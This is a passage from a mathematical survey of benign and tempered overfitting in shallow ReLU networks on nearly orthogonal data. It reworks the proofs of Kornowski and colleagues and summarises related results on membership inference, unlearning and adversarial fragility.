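The proof uses the second assumption to establish the third property, because the chance of many more flips than expected falls exponentially with $pn$. The proof already requires $d\ge50n^2\log(3n^2/\delta)$, which makes the largest overlap at most $0.2/n$. The row-sum bound from the previous section then gives the second property with $C=1.2$.

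### Fitting $k$ points costs about $\sqrt k$

Suppose one neuron without a bias has to output 1 on each of $k$ orthogonal inputs of length 1. We can choose any $a>0$ and set

$$v=a,\qquad w=\frac1a\sum_{i=1}^kx_i .$$

Then $w\cdot x_i=1/a$, and the output is $a\cdot\frac1a=1$ on every one of the inputs. The squared norm depends on how we split the work between the two layers:

$$v^2+\|w\|^2=a^2+\frac{k}{a^2}.$$

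At $a=1$ the squared norm is $k+1$. It is smallest at $a^2=\sqrt k$, where both terms equal $\sqrt k$ and the total is $2\sqrt k$. For 100 points, this choice of $a$ reduces the squared norm from 101 to 20.

*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) gives the general argument. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c>0$ and dividing its output weight by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. Since $v^2+\|w\|^2\ge2|v|\|w\|$, with equality when $|v|=\|w\|$, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the neuron's incoming and output weights have equal norms. That paper's norm leaves out the biases, but the norm here includes them, so the minimum is $2|v|\sqrt{\|w\|^2+b^2}$.

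Training tends to produce this split by itself. Boursier and colleagues show that, in a network without biases, gradient flow keeps $v_j^2-\|w_j\|^2$ constant for every neuron, so neurons that start very small end up almost balanced. At a KKT point the balance is exact, meaning $v_j^2=\|w_j\|^2+b_j^2$. We get this by multiplying the stationarity condition for $v_j$ by $v_j$ and taking the inner product of the condition for $(w_j,b_j)$ with $(w_j,b_j)$, since both right-hand sides then equal $v_j\sum_i\lambda_iy_i\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x_i+b_j)$.

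A bias can do the same with a much smaller norm. A neuron with $w=0$ and $v=b=1$ outputs 1 on every input and has squared norm 2, however many inputs there are. Producing the same output on $n$ orthogonal inputs through the weights requires a squared norm of $2\sqrt n$.

The two norms to compare are of order $\sqrt{|I_+|}$ and $\sqrt{|I_-|}$, as in the lemmas of Kornowski and colleagues. Their informal summary of the proof omits the square roots. The square roots affect the theorem because their ratio is about $1/\sqrt p$, the factor in the fifth assumption.

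### Without large biases, the correct labels are expensive

Define the bias part of the network as

$$B=\sum_{j=1}^mv_j\,\sigma(b_j).$$

This is the output at $x=0$ and at any input perpendicular to all the weight vectors. Lemma B.2 shows that if $B\le\tfrac12$, then $\|\theta\|^2$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt{|I_+|}$.

Take a training point $x_i$ with label $+1$. The network outputs at least 1 there, so the weights have to supply at least $\tfrac12$. Changing the input of a ReLU by some amount changes its output by no more than that amount, which gives

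$$\tfrac12\le N_\theta(x_i)-B\le\sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,|w_j\cdot x_i|\le\sqrt{\sum_jv_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(w_j\cdot x_i)^2}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Let $V=\sum_jv_j^2$ be the squared norm of the output weights and $W=\sum_j\|w_j\|^2$ that of the input weights. Applying the inequality, squaring and rearranging gives $\sum_j(w_j\cdot x_i)^2\ge1/(4V)$ at every positively labelled point.

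Now sum over those points. For any single weight vector $w$, the bound on the Gram matrix implies $\sum_i(w\cdot x_i)^2\le C\|w\|^2$, and therefore

$$\frac{|I_+|}{4V}\le\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n(w_j\cdot x_i)^2\le CW .$$

This step depends on near-orthogonality. If the inputs were exactly orthogonal, the inner products $w\cdot x_i$ would be the components of $w$ along $n$ perpendicular directions, so their squares could not sum to more than $\|w\|^2$. For example, a weight vector of length 1 can have inner product 1 with one input, but it cannot have an inner product above 0.1 with all of 100 inputs at once. If all the inputs were identical, the norm of the Gram matrix would be $n$, and one short weight vector would fit every positive label.

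Kornowski and colleagues finish by replacing both $V$ and $W$ with $\|\theta\|^2$, which yields $\|\theta\|^2\ge\tfrac12\sqrt{|I_+|/C}$. (They print a slightly smaller constant.) This wastes a factor of two, because $V$ and $W$ cannot both be as large as their sum. Since $V+W\ge2\sqrt{VW}$, the same inequality gives

$$\|\theta\|^2\ge\sqrt{\frac{|I_+|}{C}} .$$

The proof uses only the fact that the network outputs at least 1 on the positively labelled points, not the other KKT conditions or the number of neurons. Spreading the output over many neurons does not avoid the bound, because the bound already sums over all of them.

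### A network that fits only the exceptions

Lemma B.3 constructs a much smaller network that uses its biases. Let $k=|I_-|$ be the number of wrong labels and let

$$u=\sum_{i\in I_-}x_i$$

be the sum of the inputs that carry them. For an even number of neurons $m$, half of the neurons have

$$w_j=-\frac{2}{\sqrt{m\sqrt k}}\,u,\qquad b_j=\frac{2}{\sqrt{m\sqrt k}},\qquad v_j=2\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt k}{m}},$$

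and the other half have the opposite $w_j$, the opposite $v_j$ and no bias. If $m$ is odd, one neuron stays at zero. The scaling looks complicated, but it only divides the work evenly between neurons and layers. In every neuron, the output weight times the common factor in $w_j$ is $4/m$ in size, so the whole network computes

$$N(x)=2\,\sigma(1-u\cdot x)-2\,\sigma(u\cdot x).$$

If the inputs were exactly orthogonal, $u\cdot x_i$ would be 0 at every correctly labelled point and 1 at every flipped one, and the outputs would be $2$ and $-2$. With nearly orthogonal inputs, the other points shift $u\cdot x_i$ a little. The lemma assumes $p\le\tfrac14$, so at most half the labels are wrong, and

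$$d\ge50\,n^2\log(3n^2/\delta).$$

Each shift is then at most $\tfrac n2\cdot\tfrac{0.2}n=0.1$. The output is at least $2(0.9)-2(0.1)=1.6$ on the correctly labelled points and at most $-1.6$ on the flipped ones, so the network satisfies all the margin constraints.

Its squared norm has three parts. The input weights contribute $4\|u\|^2/\sqrt k$, which is at most $4.4\sqrt k$ because $\|u\|^2\le1.1k$. The output weights contribute $4\sqrt k$ and the biases $2/\sqrt k$. Kornowski and colleagues print $2\sqrt k$ for the output weights, but their final bound,

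$$\|\theta\|^2\le9\sqrt{|I_-|},$$

still holds for this network once there are at least four wrong labels. The theorem's second assumption makes fewer than that unlikely if $c_2$ is large enough.

This network also generalises well. It outputs a negative number only where $u\cdot x>\tfrac12$. When the inputs are nearly orthogonal, $u$ has length about $\sqrt k$, so this region is a cap of the sphere at height about $1/(2\sqrt k)$ in the direction of $u$. All the flipped points lie inside the cap, at height about $1/\sqrt k$. By the earlier bound on caps, the cap's share of the sphere is at most about $e^{-d/(8k)}$. With 10 wrong labels in 10,000 dimensions, this bound is about $10^{-54}$. The network is therefore wrong only on one connected region, and a new input almost never falls in it.

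The max-margin solution $\theta^*$ may differ from the constructed network, but it has the smallest norm of any network that meets the constraints. Its norm is therefore at most that of the constructed network, so $\|\theta^*\|^2\le9\sqrt{|I_-|}$.

### The two costs clash when few labels are wrong

Suppose, for contradiction, that a network satisfies the theorem's assumptions but has $B\le\tfrac12$. By Lemma B.2, its squared norm is at least a constant times $\sqrt{(1-\tfrac32p)n}$. By Lemma B.3 and the fifth assumption, it is at most

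$$\frac{c_4}{\sqrt p}\cdot9\sqrt{\tfrac32pn}=9c_4\sqrt{\tfrac32n}.$$

Both bounds grow like $\sqrt n$, and the noise rate has cancelled from the upper bound. If $c_4$ is small enough, the upper bound falls below the lower bound, which is impossible, so $B>\tfrac12$.

Take $n=1{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, with exactly 10 wrong labels. The table gives the squared norms when the overlaps are negligible.

| Network | Squared norm |
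|---|---|
| Biases all zero | at least $2\sqrt{990}+2\sqrt{10}\approx69$ |
| $B\le\tfrac12$, with the bound in the proof of Lemma B.2 | at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{990}\approx15.7$ |
| $B\le\tfrac12$, with the bound that uses $V+W\ge2\sqrt{VW}$ | at least $\sqrt{990}\approx31.5$ |
| Bias network, with the bound in Lemma B.3 | at most $9\sqrt{10}\approx28.5$ |
| Bias network, rescaled to have margin 1 | $2\sqrt{11}+2\sqrt{10}\approx13.0$ |

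The constants in the paper's proof don't give a contradiction, because the lower bound of 15.7 is less than 28.5. The sharper lower bound of 31.5 is greater than 28.5, so it gives a contradiction even for the unimproved bias network. That network's output is twice as large as it needs to be, and the last row comes from halving it and choosing the best split within each neuron. A network with $B\le\tfrac12$ therefore has at least 2.4 times the squared norm of the max-margin solution.

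The same calculation works for any noise rate. For orthogonal inputs and many wrong labels, the rescaled bias network has squared norm about $4\sqrt{pn}$. A network with bias part $B<1$ has to supply $1-B$ through its weights at every correctly labelled point, which costs at least $2(1-B)\sqrt{(1-p)n}$. The max-margin solution therefore satisfies, approximately,

$$B\ge1-2\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

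Similarly, any network whose squared norm is less than $\tfrac14\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times the optimum has $B>\tfrac12$.

| Noise rate $p$ | Bias part of the max-margin solution | Excess norm that still guarantees $B>\tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | at least 0.94 | up to 7.9 times the optimum |
| 1% | at least 0.80 | up to 2.5 times |
| 5% | at least 0.54 | up to 1.1 times |
| 10% | at least 0.33 | no guarantee |

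For the exact max-margin solution, this argument guarantees a positive bias part up to a noise rate of one fifth. The constants in the written proof allow far less noise. They make $c_4$ smaller than 0.0066, and the fifth assumption can hold only if $c_4/\sqrt p\ge1$, because no network that meets the margin constraints has a smaller norm than $\theta^*$. Fewer than about 1 in 23,000 labels may therefore be wrong. Kornowski and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and in the theorem they claim only that some positive noise rate works for every $n$.

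### A new input cannot overturn the bias

It remains to show that the weights hardly change the output on a new input $x$. The inequality from Lemma B.2 applies again, now in the other direction:

$$|N_\theta(x)-B|\le\sqrt V\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^m(w_j\cdot x)^2} .$$

Training never saw $x$, so $x$ is independent of all the weights. For a fixed vector $w$ and a uniform point $x$ on the sphere, $(w\cdot x)^2$ has mean $\|w\|^2/d$, and therefore

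$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_{j=1}^m(w_j\cdot x)^2\Big]=\frac Wd .$$

The weights thus change the output by at most about $\sqrt{VW/d}$ on a typical input, which is at most $\|\theta\|^2/(2\sqrt d)$. The network's squared norm is of order $\sqrt n$, so the change is at most of order $\sqrt{n/d}$. In the example with 1,000 points, the squared norm is 31.5, so in a million dimensions the weights typically change the output by no more than 0.016, while the bias part is at least one half.

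To turn this into a bound on the clean test error, note that the network can be wrong only if $\sum_j(w_j\cdot x)^2\ge1/(4V)$. By Markov's inequality, the probability is at most

$$\frac{4VW}{d}\le\frac{\|\theta\|^4}{d},$$

which is about 0.1% in the example. Concentration of measure gives a much smaller probability. The square root of $\sum_j(w_j\cdot x)^2$ changes by at most $\sqrt W\,\|x-x'\|$ between two inputs $x$ and $x'$, so the error is at most $Ce^{-cd/n}$ for some constants $C$ and $c$, once $d$ is a large enough multiple of $n$.

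The norm bound alone also rules out the harmful neuron described earlier, $-A\,\sigma(q\cdot x)$, where $A$ is a large constant and $q$ is a unit vector perpendicular to every training input. On a new input, $|q\cdot x|$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so $A$ must be about $\sqrt d/2$ to cancel a bias part of one half. The neuron's squared norm is then at least $\sqrt d$, which is 1,000 when $d$ is one million, but the fifth assumption allows only a squared norm of order $\sqrt n$.

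Kornowski and colleagues use a different argument, which relies on the fourth assumption. By stationarity, every weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so we can write

$$\frac{w_j}{\|w_j\|}=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_{ij}x_i .$$

Because the Gram matrix is close to the identity, the coefficients satisfy $\sum_i\alpha_{ij}^2\le c$ for a constant $c$. With probability about $1-\varepsilon$, all $n$ overlaps between the new input and the training inputs are at most $\sqrt{2\log(n/\varepsilon)/d}$. Adding them up at this maximum size gives

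$$\frac{|w_j\cdot x|}{\|w_j\|}\le\sum_{i=1}^n|\alpha_{ij}|\,|x_i\cdot x|\le\sqrt{cn}\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log(n/\varepsilon)}d} .$$

Multiplying by $\sqrt{VW}$, which is of order $\sqrt n$, gives a bound of order $n\sqrt{\log(n/\varepsilon)/d}$ on the change in the output. This bound is small only if $d$ is much larger than $n^2\log(n/\varepsilon)$.

The printed version omits the factor $\sqrt n$ from the last inequality, but then bounds $\sqrt{VW}$ by $81n$ where $9\sqrt n$ would be enough. These two slips offset each other, so the paper's final inequality is correct.

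Averaging over $x$ avoids this step and makes the fourth assumption unnecessary. The conclusion then holds for every network that satisfies the margin constraints and the norm bound, whether or not it is a KKT point.

### Where the $n^2$ comes from

The proof requires $d$ to be of order $n^2$ in two places. In both, it adds up overlaps at their maximum size, as in the earlier worst-case condition.

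In Lemma B.3, the sum is $u\cdot x_i$, the total overlap of one training point with all the flipped ones. Allowing for up to $n/2$ flipped points, each with the largest overlap and the same sign, leads to the condition $d\ge50n^2\log(3n^2/\delta)$. For $n=100$ and a failure probability of $\delta=0.01$, this is

$$50\cdot100^2\cdot\log(3{,}000{,}000)\approx7.5\text{ million dimensions}.$$

For 1,000 points, the proof requires about 980 million dimensions. If we know that only 10 of 100 labels are wrong, the number of terms drops from 50 to 10 and the required dimension drops 25-fold, to the 300,000 mentioned earlier.

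The actual sum is much smaller, because overlaps with random signs mostly cancel. With 10 wrong labels in 10,000 dimensions, its typical size at a correctly labelled point is $\sqrt{k/d}\approx0.03$. The construction meets the margin constraints as long as every shift is at most $\tfrac14$ in size, which is about eight times the typical size. The network therefore almost certainly fits all 100 labels in 10,000 dimensions, although the lemma requires 750 times as many.

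The worst-case sum has the advantage that the two lemmas depend only on how many labels are wrong, not on which ones. If a training set has the first two properties, the theorem holds even when an adversary sees all the inputs and chooses which $\tfrac32pn$ labels to flip. An argument based on random signs would not give this guarantee, because the adversary could flip the labels of exactly those points that have a positive overlap with some chosen input.

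The theorem's third assumption also uses the product of two logarithms to guarantee two conditions on $d$, although the larger logarithm would be enough. Lemma B.3 requires $d$ to exceed a constant times $n^2\log(n/\delta)$, and the step for new inputs requires it to exceed a constant times $n^2\log(n/\varepsilon)$.

### How plausible is the norm assumption?

In the example with 1,000 points, the networks with squared norms 13 and 69 both fit all the labels. The fifth assumption in effect requires training to find a network like the first rather than the second. The theorem shows that such lower-norm networks generalise, but it does not establish whether gradient flow reaches one.

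An earlier result by Town and colleagues offers limited support for the assumption here. They showed that training on orthogonal inputs can come within a small factor of the minimum norm, but their networks have no biases and they train with the squared loss. Their minimum is the one in the first row of the table of squared norms, so coming within a small factor of it would not satisfy the assumption.

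Adding biases to their setting is not straightforward. Boursier and colleagues point out that one can represent a bias by giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1. But for inputs on the sphere, this raises the inner product of every pair from about 0 to about 1, so the extended inputs are no longer orthogonal and neither result applies.

The stationarity condition gives a better reason to expect large biases. By the formula given earlier, the bias of neuron $j$ is $v_j$ times the sum of the signed coefficients $\lambda_iy_i$ of all the points on which the neuron is active. The inner product $w_j\cdot x_i$ contains the same terms, but multiplies each one by that point's overlap with $x_i$, so only the term from $x_i$ itself keeps its full size. If a neuron with a positive output weight is active on 990 correctly labelled points with equal coefficients and on none of the flipped ones,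 its bias is about 990 times as large as $w_j\cdot x_i$ at each of those points. Flipped points on which a neuron is active could reduce its bias, because they enter the sum with the opposite sign and their coefficients could be much larger. Kornowski and colleagues control those coefficients in Theorem 4.3, which replaces the norm assumption with fixed output weights and a noise rate that shrinks as the network gets wider.

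## When is fitting noise on nearly orthogonal data still harmful?

In the proof for the sphere, the biases supply the correct label and the weights fit the mislabelled examples. Without biases, fitting noise can ruin predictions even when every pair of inputs is exactly orthogonal. Low dimension and noise rates near one half also cause errors. Even a network that predicts almost perfectly can reveal some of its training examples, or change its prediction after a small change to the input.

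### Networks without biases

Now suppose the task is the same, with inputs on the unit sphere and a true label that is always $+1$, but the network has no biases, so $N(x)=\sum_jv_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$. Kornowski and colleagues show in Proposition 4.4 that if such a network has two neurons and fits at least one flipped label, its clean test error is at least one half. Fitting a flipped label requires a negative output, so at least one neuron must have a negative output weight and at most one can have a positive one. The neuron with the positive weight is inactive on half of the sphere, so the output there is zero or negative, and both count as errors.

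Adding neurons does not rescue the max-margin solution. Suppose the inputs are exactly orthogonal, and let $a$ be the sum of the correctly labelled inputs and $u$ the sum of the flipped ones. At any width, the max-margin solution is then the smallest-norm network from earlier,

$$N(x)=\sigma(a\cdot x)-\sigma(u\cdot x).$$

With 990 correct and 10 flipped labels, this network is wrong on about 52% of new inputs. That figure counts as errors the quarter of inputs on which the network outputs exactly zero. Deciding those by coin flip would lower the error to about 39%. The calculation does not involve the dimension, so increasing the dimension does not reduce the error.

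Proposition 4.5 states that every network of $m$ neurons without biases has a clean test error of at least $2^{-m}$. As printed, this is false. Suppose only $x_k$ has a flipped label, and choose a unit vector $w$ that is perpendicular to $x_k$ but not to any other training input. Two neurons, with weight vectors $w$ and $-w$, can produce $|w\cdot x|$, so three neurons are enough for

$$N(x)=|w\cdot x|-0.1\,\sigma(x_k\cdot x).$$

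This network fits every label on orthogonal inputs, yet it is wrong on only about 3% of new inputs, below the proposition's lower bound of 12.5%.

The proof assumes that $k$ neurons with positive output weights are all inactive at once with probability at least $2^{-k}$. This is true if no two of their weight vectors have a negative inner product. KKT points on exactly orthogonal inputs satisfy this condition because each of these weight vectors is a sum of correctly labelled inputs with non-negative coefficients. The bound therefore holds for them, but it is weak for wide networks. With ten positive neurons, it guarantees only that the error is at least about 0.1%.

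Proposition 4.6 shows that wide networks can nevertheless have very harmful KKT points. For orthogonal inputs, give each flipped input $x_i$ its own neuron, with weight vector $x_i$ and output weight $-1$, and let one more neuron have weight vector $a$ and output weight $+1$. Any spare neurons stay at zero. The network computes

$$N(x)=\sigma(a\cdot x)-\sum_{i\in I_-}\sigma(x_i\cdot x)$$

and gives every training point an output of exactly 1 with the sign of its label. It satisfies the KKT conditions with all $\lambda_i=1$ if the output weights are fixed. If training also adjusts them, the positive neuron needs rescaling, which does not change the function.

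The product $a\cdot x$ is negative on half of all new inputs, and the probability that none of the other neurons is active is $2^{-|I_-|}$. The clean test error is therefore at least $\tfrac12-2^{-|I_-|}$, or 0.499 with 10 flipped labels, even if we count outputs of zero as correct. With 990 correct labels, the squared norm of this network is about 83, only 20% above the minimum of 69 for networks without biases. Kornowski and colleagues prove the result only for orthogonal inputs, but they expect it to extend to random inputs in high dimension.

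### Any KKT point, at a price

With biases, Theorem 4.3 covers every KKT point, without the norm assumption of Theorem 4.1. In exchange, it fixes the output weights at $+1$ for half of the neurons and $-1$ for the other half, trains only the $w_j$ and $b_j$, and requires

$$p\le\frac{c_1}{m^2},\qquad n\ge c_2\,m\log\frac1\delta,\qquad d\ge c_3\,n^4m^4\log\frac n\varepsilon\,\log\frac{n^2}\delta .$$

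The clean test error is then at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof again shows that the biases favour the label $+1$. All biases are non-negative at these KKT points, so $B$ is the total bias of the positive neurons minus that of the negative neurons. Suppose $B\le\tfrac14$. A correctly labelled point must have an output of at least 1, most of which must come from its own coefficient $\lambda_i$. Up to $m/2$ positive neurons can contribute to this output, so the proof gives only $\lambda_i\ge1/(4m)$. A flipped point with a nonzero coefficient has an output of exactly $-1$, so its coefficient is at most $\tfrac52$.

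By stationarity, the biases are sums of these coefficients. The correctly labelled points raise $B$ by at least $|I_+|/(4m)$ in total, while the flipped points lower it by at most $\tfrac52m|I_-|$. If the flipped points are much less than a $1/m^2$ fraction of the data, $B$ exceeds $\tfrac14$, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof then bounds every coefficient by $3nm$. Even if every overlap has its maximum size, the weights change the output on a new input by at most $3n^2m^2\sqrt{2\log(n/\varepsilon)/d}$. Keeping this bound small requires $d$ to be of order $n^4m^4$, up to a logarithmic factor.

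For 100 examples and 10 neurons, $n^4m^4$ is a trillion, compared with 10,000 for the $n^2$ in Theorem 4.1, before multiplying either by constants and logarithms. The constants in the proof also require the fraction of flipped labels to be below about $1/(22m^2)$, which is 1 in 220,000 for a network of 100 neurons. A training set with fewer than about 220,000 examples therefore could not contain any wrong labels. Kornowski and colleagues regard the dependence on $m$ as a limitation of their technique.

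### One dimension

In one dimension, inputs cannot be nearly orthogonal, and overfitting is tempered. Kornowski and colleagues take inputs uniform on $[0,1]$, again with a true label of $+1$. Theorem 3.1 shows that, for large $n$, the clean test error of every KKT point is between $cp^5$ and $C\sqrt p$, where $c$ and $C$ are constants. This holds for any width that allows interpolation.

The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring points that all have flipped labels. An earlier lemma shows that the slope of a KKT network can increase at most twice within such a run. If the network reached zero in all four gaps and returned to $-1$ at the three points between them, its slope would have to increase three times, so the network must be negative throughout at least one gap. Five given neighbouring points are all flipped with probability $p^5$, and gaps have a typical length of $1/n$,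 so the gaps where the network is negative together cover a share of the interval of order $p^5$.

The upper bound uses VC-dimension, which gives no useful bound for overparameterised networks in general. Here the KKT conditions limit the function's complexity even if the network is very wide. About $2p(1-p)n$ neighbouring pairs have different labels, so a network with that many neurons could fit the data. KKT networks then belong to a class whose VC-dimension is at most of order $pn$, and the standard bound gives an error of order $\sqrt{pn/n}=\sqrt p$.

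At $p=0.1$, the range from $p^5$ to $\sqrt p$ runs from 0.00001 to 0.32, before the constants. Theorem 3.2 narrows this range for KKT points that are also local minima of the max-margin problem, showing that their error is proportional to $p$. If a flipped point has correctly labelled neighbours, the output of such a network changes linearly from $-1$ at the flipped point to $+1$ at each neighbour, so the network is wrong on half of each adjacent gap. Between two correctly labelled neighbours, the output never drops below zero. For large $n$, the expected error therefore lies between $p(1-p)^2$ and $1-(1-p)^2$, or 8% and 19% at $p=0.1$.

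As with the one-nearest-neighbour rule, the flipped labels spoil about $pn$ regions, each covering about $1/n$ of the interval, so the total length of these regions does not shrink as $n$ grows.

### Between one dimension and very many

To see what happens in between, Kornowski and colleagues trained networks on 500 or 2,000 random points on the sphere, with noise rates from 5% to 50%. Most of the networks had two layers and 1,000 neurons. Training used stochastic gradient descent with the logistic loss for 20,000 passes over the data, and the results were averaged over ten random seeds. Every network fitted all of its training labels.

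The change from tempered to benign overfitting was gradual. When the dimension was low compared with $n$, the error rose roughly in proportion to $p$. As the dimension increased, the error fell towards zero, first at low noise rates, and it did so at dimensions well below those the theorems require. With 500 samples, the highest dimension in the width comparison was 10,000, while $n^2$ is 250,000.

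With 500 samples, networks of 50 and 3,000 neurons gave almost the same curves in 250, 2,000 and 10,000 dimensions. This supports the view that the dependence on $m$ in Theorem 4.3 is an artefact. Three-layer networks also behaved much like two-layer ones. Training for 100,000 passes instead of 20,000 made no difference, but convergence to a KKT point can be so slow that even longer training might still change the results.

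For noise rates near one half, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions tested. At exactly one half this is unavoidable, because the labels give no information about the correct sign. Just below one half, the majority is too small to outweigh the random effect of the weights. The earlier linear model with a bias behaves similarly. Its bias is about $1-2p$, and its weights change the output on a new input by about $\sqrt{4p(1-p)\,n/(d-n)}$. With 500 points in 10,000 dimensions, it is wrong on fewer than 0.1% of new inputs at $p=0.2$, about 19% at $p=0.4$ and about 33% at $p=0.45$.

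Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved that overfitting is tempered at intermediate dimensions for deep networks with binary weights. Their inputs are vectors of $d$ zeros and ones, and a fixed "teacher" network determines the true labels. They choose either the smallest network that fits all the noisy labels or a random one among all those that fit, rather than training by gradient descent. If each label is flipped with probability $p$, independently of the input, the test error against noisy labels is close to $2p(1-p)$, so the error against clean labels is close to $p$.

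The result applies when $n$ is much larger than $d^2\log d$ and, for uniform inputs, much smaller than $2^{d/2}$. In this range, all pairs of inputs can be nearly orthogonal after we subtract the mean. For example, among 100 billion inputs with 10,000 coordinates, the largest overlap is about 0.1. Small pairwise overlaps therefore do not guarantee benign overfitting for every way of choosing an interpolating network.

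### Outputs can reveal the training data

A network that fits each training point along its own direction may respond much more strongly to training points than to new ones. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) proves a theorem of this kind about membership inference, the task of working out whether a given example was in the training set. The theorem covers KKT points of two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs have length about $\sqrt d$, with any labels. If $n$ times the largest overlap tends to zero, then with high probability the network's output has absolute value exactly equal to the margin on every training point, but only a vanishing fraction of the margin on a new input.

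As in the linear models earlier, the network's output on a training point includes a large term from that point's squared length, while its output on a new input contains only small inner products. The KKT conditions keep the weights on these terms balanced, so the small inner products cannot add up to a large output. Someone who can only query the network could therefore tell training points from new inputs.

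In experiments with 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters, nearly all new inputs had outputs below the margin at $d=100$, and about 80% did at $d=20$. The theory suggests a dimension of at least about $n^2=400$. The paper reports test accuracy of at least 85% throughout, but this does not fit its description of the data, because with cluster centres at distance 1 from the origin and unit variance, the best possible classifier is right only 84% of the time.

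How well the size of the output distinguishes training points from new inputs depends on the length of the inputs. At length $\sqrt d$, the smallest-norm solution hardly uses its biases, so new inputs don't get large outputs. On the unit sphere, the network that Kornowski and colleagues construct gives new inputs and correctly labelled training points almost the same output, because both get it from the biases, so output size does little to tell them apart. The flipped points still stand out, because the network predicts $-1$ on them and on almost nothing else.

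The parameters can reveal more about the training set than the outputs can. By stationarity, the parameters are a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients, so the sum should not need any example from outside the training set. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *ImpMIA*, tested this on ResNet-18, a standard image network, with access to its weights and a pool of candidate images that included the training set. With the threshold set to produce no false alarms, their method identified 1.4% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.2% and 2.4% for the best competing method.

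These comparisons assume that the attacker does not know how the network was trained. When the best competing method had this information, it identified 5.0% of the training images on CINIC-10, a larger image collection, compared with 2.3% for ImpMIA. Photographs are not nearly orthogonal and ResNet-18 has many layers, so the experiments support the KKT description of trained networks more than the theorem for nearly orthogonal data.

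### Removing one example

If each example contributes its own term to the parameters, it should be possible to remove an example without retraining. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves a version of this for networks without biases and with fixed output weights. The method takes a single gradient step that increases the loss on the example to be forgotten. That example's gradient is the vector in the stationarity condition, so a step of the right size subtracts exactly its term.

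After the removal, the parameters are a weighted sum over the other examples, as stationarity for the smaller dataset requires. The removal also changes the outputs on those examples and may switch some neurons on or off, but near-orthogonality keeps these effects small. If the examples' squared lengths are within 10% of 1 and no inner product between different examples exceeds $\eta/(4nm)$, with $\eta\le0.01$, then the new parameters have cosine similarity of at least $1-82\eta/n$ with an approximate KKT point for the remaining data.

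The condition on the inner products is strict. For 100 random points on the sphere and 1,000 neurons, it requires about $3\times10^{16}$ dimensions. The correct step size also depends on the example's coefficient $\lambda_i$. In an experiment with ten points in 1,000 dimensions, steps much too large or too small left the network further from satisfying the KKT conditions.

For linear models, the unlearning step gives a result close to what retraining would produce, because the max-margin solution is unique. ReLU networks can have many KKT points, and the theorem does not show that retraining would lead to the same one, so Melamed and colleagues describe their criterion as a necessary condition for successful unlearning. They also prove that, for two Gaussian clusters with opposite labels, the network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly both before and after the step.

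### Small changes to the input

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that networks trained on nearly orthogonal data can be easy to fool. Their inputs have length $\sqrt d$, at least a fraction $c$ of the labels have each sign, and $n$ times the largest overlap is at most about one third. Then at every KKT point, a single vector

$$z=\eta\sum_{i=1}^ny_ix_i,\qquad \eta>0,$$

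is enough to flip the predictions on the whole training set. One subtracts it from the positively labelled inputs and adds it to the negatively labelled ones. Relative to the length of the inputs, $z$ has length at most of order $1/(c\sqrt n)$, whatever the width of the network.

The vector $z$ works because every weight vector is a combination of training inputs. Moving a positively labelled input by $-z$ lowers the pre-activation of every neuron with a positive output weight and raises it for every neuron with a negative one. Each pre-activation changes only a little, but all the changes push the network's output down.

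An example with $d$ orthogonal inputs shows why a small norm encourages sensitivity to small input changes. If each input has its own neuron, with weight vector $2x_j/d$ and bias $-1$, each neuron is active only near its own input, and flipping a prediction takes a change of at least half the input's length. Replacing the weight vector with $x_j/d$ and the bias with 0 gives the same training outputs with a smaller norm. But every input then lies at the threshold of all the other neurons, so a small change can activate many of them at once. With $d=10{,}000$, inputs of length 100, and equal numbers of positive and negative labels, a change of length 2.8 turns an output of $+1$ into $-1$.

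Vardi and colleagues prove that similar robust networks exist whenever the overlaps stay below a constant less than 1. But these networks only memorise the training data. Their neurons are inactive on almost every new input, so the networks output zero there. The comparison therefore shows that training misses a more robust way to fit the data, but it doesn't show that training misses one that also generalises.

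The experiments used random inputs and labels chosen by coin flip, so the networks could fit only noise. The theorem covers random datasets of up to about $\sqrt d$ examples, but in experiments with as many as $d^{1.5}$, shifting the inputs along a single direction still flipped the network's prediction on every training point at the margin. The shifts were much shorter than $\sqrt d$, and at least 92% of the training points were at the margin. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

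Margin maximisation does not always lead to fragile predictions. In the example with two neurons and two training points, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that gradient flow places the decision boundary exactly halfway between the points, which is as robust as possible.

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues concerns training points, but a network with low clean test error can be just as fragile on new inputs. Kornowski and colleagues construct a network on the unit sphere whose prediction changes where $u\cdot x=\tfrac12$. Here $u$ is the sum of the $k$ inputs with flipped labels, and its length is about $\sqrt k$. When $d$ is much larger than $k$, $u\cdot x$ is close to 0 on a new input, so moving the input by slightly more than $1/(2\sqrt k)$ in the direction of $u$ makes the prediction wrong. The same shift works for almost every new input. It is about 16% of the input's length with 10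 flipped labels and 1.6% with 1,000.

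## What changes when the correct label depends on the input?

The model's biases can produce the correct label on every input if that label is always $+1$, as in the theorem of Kornowski and colleagues. When the label depends on the input, the model has to find a direction in input space that predicts it. As an earlier example showed, this signal direction is hard to find when the inputs are high-dimensional and isotropic, so most proofs assume that the inputs vary much more along it than along any other direction.

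### Two noisy clusters

The simplest such model is a special case of the one that Hashimoto and colleagues use, with two clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$:

$$x=y\mu+z .$$

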